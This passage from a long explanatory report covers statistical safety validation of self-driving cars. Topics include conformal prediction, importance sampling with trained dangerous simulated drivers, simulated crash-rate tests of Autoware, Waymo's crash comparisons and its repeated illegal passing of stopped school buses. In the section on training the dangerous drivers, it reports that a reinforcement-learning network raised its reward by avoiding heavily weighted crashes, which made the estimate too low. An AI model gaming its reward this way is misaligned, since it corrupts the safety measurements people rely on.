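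This is more useful to a planner than a 24-metre circle, because errors about road users far from the path hardly matter. But the guarantee applies only to the planner that the engineers calibrated, so they must recalibrate after any update that changes its choices. The guarantee is also still an average over sessions like those in the calibration set.

### Calibrating the chance of staying safe

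A car that steers directly from camera images may produce no forecast positions to draw circles around. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) instead predicts the chance that such a car will be safe a set number of frames later. The method groups past predictions with similar chances, repeatedly draws samples from each group, and compares each sample's average prediction with the share of its cases that turned out safe. Conformal prediction then bounds the difference.

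With a 95 percent target, the limits held 96.2 percent of the time for a simulated racing car and 98.5 percent for a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. The limits averaged 9.2 percentage points for the racing car and 6.3 for the small car. A predicted 90 percent chance that the racing car would stay on the track therefore meant a chance between about 81 and 99 percent. This range applies to the average of a group of similar predictions, so an individual prediction can be much further off.

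The width of an interval depends only on the predicted chance, so an over-confident prediction gets the same interval as a well-founded one. Unfamiliar situations may therefore not produce the wider intervals that Mao and colleagues suggest will serve as a warning. In their tests, a network that judged whether an image of the racing car was safe mistook 0.4 percent of unsafe images for safe ones under normal conditions, but 52.8 percent when the images were distorted forecasts unlike its training data. Adapting the network to each new image reduced the higher error rate to 7.1 percent.

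### How small δ can be

With n calibration cases, δ can be no smaller than 1/(n + 1). This minimum is about 0.07 percent for the 1,500 runs in CARLA, and 0.002 percent for all the nuScenes movements that Long and colleagues used. It applies to a single forecast, and at this minimum the radius would be the largest error in the calibration set.

Road safety requires a far smaller δ. Suppose a car has one encounter per mile in which a miss would kill someone. To match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, δ would have to be about one in 92 million, which requires 92 million calibration cases. To be 95 percent confident that the bound holds for the particular calibration set they collected, the engineers would need 275 million cases, by the rule of three.

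Most misses would not kill anyone, because the car keeps making new forecasts and the person may have moved out of its way. If only one miss in a thousand were fatal (an invented figure), about 92,000 cases would be enough for the average guarantee. A large company could collect that many. But the CARLA experiment allowed a 5 percent chance of breaking the safety distance in every 15 seconds, which among pedestrians would mean once every five minutes on average.

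Even with larger calibration sets, prediction regions can be too large to be useful. Shu and colleagues found that regions at intersections roughly doubled in area each time δ was halved. The distance a road user can travel in eight seconds limits this growth, but a region that includes everywhere they could go gives the planner almost no information.

A company could accept a δ of 5 percent and rely on emergency braking to handle the misses. If the braking failed once in a thousand misses, the combined failure rate would be one in 20,000. To claim that figure, the company would have to measure how often the braking fails on the misses themselves, because a fault in the tracker could cause both the bad forecast and the late braking, as it did in Tempe.

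## Estimating crash rates with simulated dangerous drivers

Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that even a simulator needs an enormous number of tests to estimate how often they happen. Importance sampling reduces that number. It makes the simulated drivers around the car dangerous much more often than real drivers are, then corrects the count of crashes for the exaggeration. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control these drivers and needed only about one two-thousandth of the usual number of tests. (Shuo Feng, who led this work at the University of Michigan, is not the Feng behind *UniTraj*.)

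### How many ordinary tests a crash rate requires

Let p be the probability of a crash in one test, such as a drive of fixed length. The tester runs n independent tests and divides the number of crashes by n. For small p, the standard error of this estimate is about √(p/n). A confidence interval extends z standard errors to each side, where z is 1.645 for 90 percent confidence. As a fraction of p, that margin is:

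ε = z√(p/n) / p = z/√(np)

Solving for n gives the number of tests:

n = z²/(ε²p)

In Feng's basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway and crashed with probability 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary traffic. For a margin of 30 percent:

n = 1.645² / (0.3² × 1.58 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸

That many drives total about 47 million miles. The expected number of crashes, np, equals z²/ε², which is about 30 here, so the tester has to wait for about 30 crashes however rare they are. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 96 deaths comes from the same formula, with 95 percent confidence and a margin of 20 percent.

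### Counting each crash at less than one

Let x stand for everything the other drivers do during a test. P(x) is its probability under the naturalistic distribution, which describes how often manoeuvres occur in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation. The crash probability is the sum of P(x) over every x that ends in a crash. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

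p = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)]

The right-hand side is the average test result in the altered simulation if each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the crash's weight.

Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in sharply in one ordinary test out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 2 percent of those cut-ins and never otherwise (invented figures). The true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 in a million. The tester now makes the driver cut in half the time, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 10,000 tests, about 5,000 include a cut-in and 100 end in a crash. The estimate is correct:

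100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002

A margin of 30 percent would take 15 million ordinary tests but only about 3,000 of these.

A real test involves many decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. In the example, the ratio is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, when the driver does not cut in. If the tester altered 20 decisions in the same way, a test in which none of the 20 drivers cut in would have a weight of about a million. A single crash could then outweigh thousands of others, and the estimate would again need a huge number of tests. Feng's team therefore alters one vehicle at a time, and only at moments when it could cause a crash. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities and have a ratio of 1.

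Zhao and colleagues had already used importance sampling for lane changes in 2016, and O'Kelly and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a complete driving system on a simulated highway. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues tried on self-driving cars in 2018, instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash. This gives engineers a plausible failure to study but does not estimate the crash rate. According to Feng and colleagues, earlier methods based on staged scenarios worked mainly for short scenes with few other road users.

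### Training the dangerous drivers

A simulation with dangerous drivers needs a way to choose which vehicle misbehaves, when, and how often. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can choose the vehicle. For each nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the natural probability of every possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adds the results. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the dangerous one. In the 2023 study, a neural network then set the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre, between 0.001 and 0.999.

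The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices, receives a reward at the end of each test and adjusts its choices to increase it. The reward was zero if there was no crash and negative if there was one, with larger crash weights giving lower rewards. This favours frequent crashes with small weights, which make the estimate more precise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at such tasks because almost nothing happens in most of the data. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the "curse of rarity". The events of interest are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most data contain very little information about them. In Liu and Feng's view, the problem does not depend on whether the distribution of these events has a long tail. On average, the uneventful data do not move the network in any direction, but they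 add random noise to every adjustment. If one step in N matters, then under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the adjustments is at least N times as large when training on all the data as it would be when training on the important steps alone.

Dense reinforcement learning keeps only the critical steps, in which a driver's choice could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins them together. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes into the car. The method drops the 28 steps between the two manoeuvres, which makes it much easier for the network to learn the link between the cut-in and the crash.

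That crash comes from a preliminary experiment in which the network controlled eight vehicles and was trained only to cause as many crashes as possible. The method discarded 80.5 percent of complete tests and 99.3 percent of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same settings made no progress.

If the network learns only from tests that its current version generates, it can never learn about a type of crash that it doesn't already produce. It can also improve its reward by avoiding crashes that have large weights. When Feng's team trained it this way, the crash rate in training rose but the final estimate was too low. They therefore generated the training data using a fixed rule that triggered the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1 percent.

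### Fewer tests for the same precision

The table shows how many tests each approach needed for a margin of 30 percent:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained drivers | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10³ | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 × 10⁶ | 3.76 × 10³ | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 156 | 160,000 |
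| Urban test track, real car | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 117 | 180,000 |

The first three rows are results from simulation alone. For the track trials, the team tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two empty tracks in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio and made them react to its movements.

The track figures are not comparable with the others because the team used a simpler traffic model for the track trials. The full model would have required around 10,000 laps, which was too much work for a university group. The university's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (Mcity, 2023), gives a factor of one thousand in its headline, but the 99.99 percent reduction in test miles in its text would be a factor of 10,000.

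To check that both approaches give the same answer, Feng's team also ran about 234 million ordinary tests on the two-lane highway and 3.15 million with the trained drivers. The trained drivers raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test. After weighting, the two approaches' rates for different types and severities of crash agreed within the margin of error. But the ordinary tests must have produced only about 37 crashes (2.34 × 10⁸ × 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 37). The margin of error is therefore about 27 percent for the total crash rate and much wider for any single type of crash.

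### Crashes that count too much

The method needed 91,000 tests because the crashes had very unequal weights. Otherwise, the 20,000-fold increase in crashes should have reduced the number of tests by the same factor, to about 9,400.

Unequal weights can also make a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose that in one test out of 100,000 the next lane is empty, the vehicle ahead reverses, and the tested car from the earlier example always hits it. This raises the true crash probability from 2 to 12 in a million. The simulation has not made this event more frequent, so each such crash has a weight of 1. In 10,000 tests, there is a 90 percent chance that no vehicle reverses. The tester then estimates about 2 in a million, a sixth of the true value, with an apparent margin of error of only 16 percent. If one vehicle does reverse, the estimate is about 102 in a million. The estimates are right on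 average, but any single one is likely to be badly wrong.

The choice of dangerous vehicle could cause this error in practice. In Liu and colleagues' version, the program estimates the chance of a crash from a model of how people drive, because it has no access to the tested software. If people can easily handle a manoeuvre that the software handles badly, the program will underestimate the chance of a crash and seldom make the manoeuvre more frequent. The resulting crashes will be rare in the simulation and have large weights.

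Liu and colleagues allow for such errors by also sampling manoeuvres that the program rates as less dangerous. In principle, this lets the tests include a crash that the program failed to predict, but a few thousand tests may still miss it. A tester can get some warning by reporting the largest weights alongside the crash rate and checking whether a handful of crashes account for most of that rate.

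### Autoware in a simulated town

Feng's study included only other vehicles. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. Each hazard has a trigger condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a pedestrian may run across the road against a red light, or a cyclist may swerve without warning. The designers intend each probability to reflect how often the event happens on real roads.

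The same group has used the simulator to estimate Autoware's crash rate in a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test town. Sun's team reported 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, reported 3.01 × 10⁻³, or one every 330 miles. Both papers report about 936 hours of computing time, but the first reports about 6,000 test runs and the second about 3,500.

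The first paper estimated Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times that of human drivers, and the second at about 1,000 times. More than half of this drop comes from a change in the human baseline, from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. With the old baseline, the second estimate would be about 1,600 times the human rate.

The tests also exposed specific faults, which are useful to know about even if the estimated crash rate is wrong. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car that had a red light, because Autoware's trajectory prediction ignored traffic signals.

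Neither paper's main results give a separate crash rate for pedestrians or cyclists. Liu and colleagues tested pedestrian crossings separately, among 14 basic driving skills. They ran each case three times and excluded those that would require harder braking than they had observed in human drivers. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of runs without a crosswalk and in none of the 150 runs with one. The team deliberately chose more high-risk cases, so the 79 percent is not a crash rate for ordinary traffic, but it reveals a large weakness that testing only at crosswalks would have missed. Uber's software in Tempe also treated people differently away from crosswalks.

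On the real track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all five tests with a child dummy crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and all five with a vehicle turning left across its path. The Tesla had to detect both with its own sensors. With only five tests of each scenario, the failure rate in either one could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Other recent work looks for failures without estimating how common they are. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests of Baidu's Apollo software and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. These counts don't give a crash rate, because the program repeatedly altered the most hazardous scenarios to create new ones, and the 520 include cases in which the car got stuck or didn't complete its route.

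*CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses accident data to choose a simulated vehicle and its manoeuvre in advance, such as a cut-in at a set time, and then adapts only the path. A simulated driver who follows a fixed path may miss the tested car if it brakes, while one who is free to replan may end up performing a different manoeuvre. In 200 recorded scenes, the chosen vehicle hit the tested car at least as often as an earlier method's did in three of four comparisons, and it hit other traffic and left the road less often in all four. This test can show which planner copes better with a given cut-in, but its contact rates apply only to the chosen scenes, not to miles of driving.

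### Unbiased compared with what?

Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" to mean that their method gives the same result, on average, as ordinary tests in their traffic model. The mathematics supports this as long as the altered simulation can produce every crash that the model can. They also make a stronger claim, that results from the model "can represent the safety performance of AVs in the real world", which depends on how accurate the model is.

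A crash's weight is proportional to the natural probability of what the other drivers did. If the model makes a manoeuvre half as common as it really is, crashes caused by that manoeuvre count half as much as they should. If the model contains no cyclists who ride against traffic, P(x) is zero for every encounter with one. A tester could add such cyclists to the simulation, but crashes with them would have a weight of zero until the tester estimated how common these cyclists are. Using the 13.7 percent measured in Changsha instead of the 4.6 percent measured in Tempe's bike lanes would about triple the estimated rate of these crashes.

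Dangerous driving is also hard to learn from recordings that contain hardly any crashes. In the simulator used for the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues represent human error by giving each driver a small probability, at every step, of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They compare the distribution of simulated crash types with real statistics, scale each error's probability up or down by a factor of at most two, and repeat until the distributions match.

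With only simulated human drivers, the virtual town had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. In their second paper, Liu and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the simulator is realistic, but it is weak evidence because they had already adjusted the drivers' errors to reproduce real crash statistics. A better test would be to calibrate the simulator in one town and predict the crashes in another. The paper also reports the simulator's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but the team had no real data to compare them with.

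Simulated drivers that crash as often as human drivers also may not treat a self-driving car realistically. In one of Sun's tests, a vehicle cut in, Autoware braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly, and the vehicle behind ran into it. How often this happens on a real road depends on how closely people watch a hesitant car ahead, and statistics on crashes between human drivers may not capture that.

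In robotics, *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven learned simulators with reference tests and finds that a simulator can track robots' overall success rates well but misrepresent how, when and under what conditions the robots fail.

These doubts hardly change the conclusion about Autoware. Its estimated crash rate is a thousand times the human rate, so it would still be far worse than a human driver even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of ten. But for a system about as safe as a human driver, an error of a factor of two could change whether it is judged safer or less safe than a human.

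Liu and Feng acknowledge that an inaccurate simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Feng's team suggest collecting more data to extend the traffic model to conditions such as weather. In their 2026 assessment, Liu and colleagues list simulating realistic human behaviour and realistic sensor data as unsolved problems, and suggest that generative models could help with both.

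### Generated camera and lidar scenes

All of these crash-rate estimates left out perception. In the simulations and the track trials, the driving software received the true positions of the surrounding vehicles, so it could not overlook or mislabel anything. A system with the fault that led to the Tempe crash could have done well in such a test, because nothing would have made its labels change.

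*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulates perception errors directly, using a generative model to produce sequences of observation errors that make a simulated car crash. The "failure rate" it reports is the share of generated runs that end in a collision. A high rate means that the generator wastes little computing time, but it doesn't measure how often such errors happen on the road.

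A more ambitious approach is to generate the sensor data. A driving world model is a generative model that predicts how a scene will develop, usually as video, depending on what the car does. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which produces camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, so the Waymo model can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the behaviour of other road users or the weather, and can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar. In one example, the simulation starts with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and continues with generated images as Waymo's car avoids it.

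The announcement gives no failure rate for any of these scenes, and no published result seems to derive one from them. Importance sampling would require the natural probability of each scene and its probability in the simulation. Waymo could estimate the natural probability from its driving records for hazards that its cars meet regularly, but it could do little more than guess for an elephant. The car's perception also has to succeed and fail in the same places in the generated scenes as in real ones, which is a stricter requirement than looking realistic.

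World models may also generate too few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage recorded shortly before real collisions. The models often generated futures without the collision. The paper attributes this to their training data, in which dangerous moments almost always end safely. A crash rate estimated with such a model would be too low.

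About half the training samples for the paper's own model come from a collection of accident videos. The model predicts collisions more reliably and seldom generates false ones in routine driving. But crashes are far more common in its training data than in real traffic, so the share of its generated videos that end in a crash is not an estimate of the real crash rate.

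## Waymo's crash record and its failures at stopped school buses

Waymo's is the only American robotaxi fleet whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver and its competitors don't. Waymo has also described how it tests its software before its cars carry passengers without a driver.

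### An attentive driver as the pass mark

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated conflicts in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve. To pass, the car must do at least as well as NIEON, a model of a human driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict". No real driver is always in that state, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

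The most important part of the model is its response time. In real traffic it is often unclear when a driver should have started to react, because many hazards develop gradually. Waymo's researchers start the clock at the first surprising evidence and assume that the driver responds once enough of it has accumulated, an approach that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises. The time the surprising event takes to unfold is the ramp-up time. The researchers fitted a straight line to recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road:

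response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Suppose a is 0.4 seconds and b is 0.7 (invented figures). If a pedestrian darts out and the ramp-up time is half a second, NIEON responds after 0.75 seconds. If a car drifts across the lane line over two seconds, NIEON responds after 1.8 seconds.

Waymo makes the test harder by lowering a, which is roughly like choosing a quicker driver from the human population. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, but the paper doesn't give either value. At 12 metres per second, lowering a by 0.2 seconds means the car travels 2.4 metres less before the driver responds. The simulator also gives NIEON an advantage no human has, because it tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best.

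For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict, so good results in one group could not hide bad results in another. In each group, the car could have no more collisions than NIEON, both in total and among those with a high risk of serious injury. A risk counted as high at a probability of 10 percent for adult pedestrians and cyclists and 1.5 percent for children.

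The software passed, but the paper gives no collision counts and groups cyclists with pedestrians. Scooter and skateboard riders passed close to Waymo's cars at high speed 17 times as often in the two city centres as in suburban Chandler, so the engineers added scenarios such as riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk or travelling the wrong way along the road.

Most of the scenarios used sensor recordings from a test track, so these tests included perception, unlike the Autoware tests. Waymo also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with dummies and required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happened there.

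To gauge how complete the collection was, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that could have followed when a test driver took over on the road. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent. Vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways, a fairly ordinary hazard, accounted for nearly half of those 106.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study Waymo first circulated in 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software and NIEON in simulations of real fatal collisions. In 16 conflicts that somebody else started, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and Waymo's software by 93 percent. The software had the lower risk in all 16. NIEON avoided ten of the collisions, made five less severe and failed to improve one.

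This is good evidence that the software reacts well, although it covers only 16 conflicts and all the researchers worked for Waymo. It's weaker evidence about how the car drives before a conflict. Scanlon and colleagues distinguished avoiding a conflict from responding to one, and used NIEON only for the response. In the pre-launch tests, when a new software version slowed earlier for pedestrians, NIEON also began to react at a different moment, so its result depends partly on how the car had approached.

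That matters for crashes like the one in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and that Waymo said the injuries were minor. Koopman criticised the car's speed, but a NIEON comparison would start with the child's sudden appearance.

### The road record through June 2026

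By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts come from Waymo's published data or follow from its percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected for humans | Reduction (%) | 95% interval (%) |
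|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 | 79–85 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 | 85–99 |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93 | 84–97 |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86 | 74–94 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82 | 63–92 |

The intervals treat each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for independent rare events. For cyclists, a long-run average of 17.1 crashes over this distance would produce nine or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, and an average of 4.1 would produce nine or more just as rarely. Dividing these averages by the 65 crashes expected of human drivers gives 6 to 26 percent, a reduction of 74 to 94 percent. The calculation assumes that the 65 is correct. Random error in the human figures is small because they come from billions of miles, but the interval does not account for any mistake in how Waymo built the comparison.

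Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo has had three crashes in the "serious injury or death" category, of which between zero and three could have been fatal. If there were no deaths, the 95 percent upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. If there were three, the data would be compatible with a rate anywhere from well below the human rate to nearly three times that rate. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it's a crude benchmark for city streets.

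Waymo's 86 percent reduction in cyclist crashes is an average over all cyclists. If wrong-way riding played the same part in the expected 65 crashes as in California's serious bicycle crashes (13.6 percent), it would account for about nine of them. Waymo had nine cyclist crashes in total. If all nine involved wrong-way riders, its cars would be no better than human drivers at handling those riders, despite the overall reduction. The summary figures don't show how many of the nine involved wrong-way riders, but the crash reports could.

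Rear-end crashes fell much less than most other types. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

The human figures start from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile:

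human benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

Say a city centre has 6 injury crashes per million miles and its suburbs have 2. If people do 20 percent of their driving in the centre, the citywide rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 percent of its driving there, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

The calculation counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet counts every crash involving one of its cars, so comparing that count with the number of human crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

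People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. The 32 percent figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The benchmark for serious injuries does not include this correction.

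### The insurance institute's count

In *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, covering 2021 to 2024. These include trivial contacts that no driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

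Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is a 68 percent reduction, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent if the human rate is correct. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own result. This estimate has changed little as the fleet has grown. *Kusano*'s first comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found an 80 percent reduction, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

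The judgement about what a reasonable person would report is the weak point of the method, but only a very large error would reverse the result. Waymo would need about 203 qualifying crashes, instead of 64, to match the human rate. Any bias may also make Waymo look worse in the comparison, because real drivers often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, and the human count leaves those crashes out.

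Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. IIHS notes that the Austin sample was small because Waymo began limited operation there in 2024. To illustrate, if the Austin figure came from five crashes, a hypothetical number, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 66 percent below the human rate to 143 percent above it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

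The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain by chance alone. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, compared with the 35 percent reduction in the IIHS study, which also counted crashes with only property damage. IIHS used regional mileage, whereas Waymo adjusts for the time its cars spend on harder streets in dense districts. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each difference contributes to the gap.

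### Is the average human the right comparison?

Critics object that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could do better than average and still drive worse than a sober adult. Waymo replies that its cars replace this whole mix of drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Simulations using NIEON partly make up for the missing data, but they can't provide a crash rate.

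The average for human drivers also includes old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and may also distort the comparison. But crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82 percent below the benchmark, and airbags inflate whether or not the robotaxi has a passenger. The effect of time of day is less certain. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

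Outsiders also depend on Waymo for the mileage and on the company's reports for the crashes. The reports are public, companies face penalties for leaving crashes out, and Waymo publishes files that let anyone repeat the calculation. These safeguards are substantial, but a required report can still omit something important, as Cruise's did when it left out the dragging. IIHS mainly criticizes the federal system, because other companies don't have to disclose their mileage and because reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

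The comparison also combines many versions of the software, because Waymo needs enough miles for a reliable estimate. But an average over several years changes very little when one release introduces a new fault, as a release did in August 2025.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo passing such a bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus. It passed close to students getting off, turned left and continued down the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

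NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, traces the fault to trajectory prediction and planning. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and made it drive on to clear the road.

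The software had passed 100 million driverless miles in July, one month before that release introduced the fault, so those miles could not have revealed it. A test plan that covered only the altered code might also have missed the fault, because the release did not change the bus-related feature itself.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the school bus before its stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

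Officials in Austin were not satisfied. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 documented incidents there and asked whether the company would stop operating at the times in question. Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

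### After the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case in Austin on 12 January, though its findings are preliminary. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers went past the bus in another lane. The Waymo then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a fifth human driver followed.

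The car had detected the hazard, stopped and requested help in time, but a human gave it the wrong answer. The November fix was supposed to stop the software from prioritizing traffic flow over the bus's signals, and it may have worked as intended in this case. Testing only the software would not have revealed the human's error.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" of them occurred after 17 November 2025. The totals are confidential. The filing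 lists eight citations from the Austin school district, while Reuters counted 19 violations there and six in Atlanta.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". NHTSA can follow a recall query with a demand for a wider recall, though the query itself is not a finding that the remedy failed.

Most incidents came after the fix, so it didn't end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period since then includes most of a school year. If there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 35 school weeks (invented figures), 60 percent would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number fell from 1.1 to 0.4. To tell whether the fix helped, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped bus, and it requested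 that data for each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

### How both records can be true

After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". He is right about the overall crash rate, but crash data won't reveal the school bus problem, however many miles it covers, because passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone is not a crash.

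The contribution of stopped buses to the injury rate is a product of three numbers:

injuries per mile = (bus encounters per mile) × (chance of passing illegally) × (chance that a pass injures someone)

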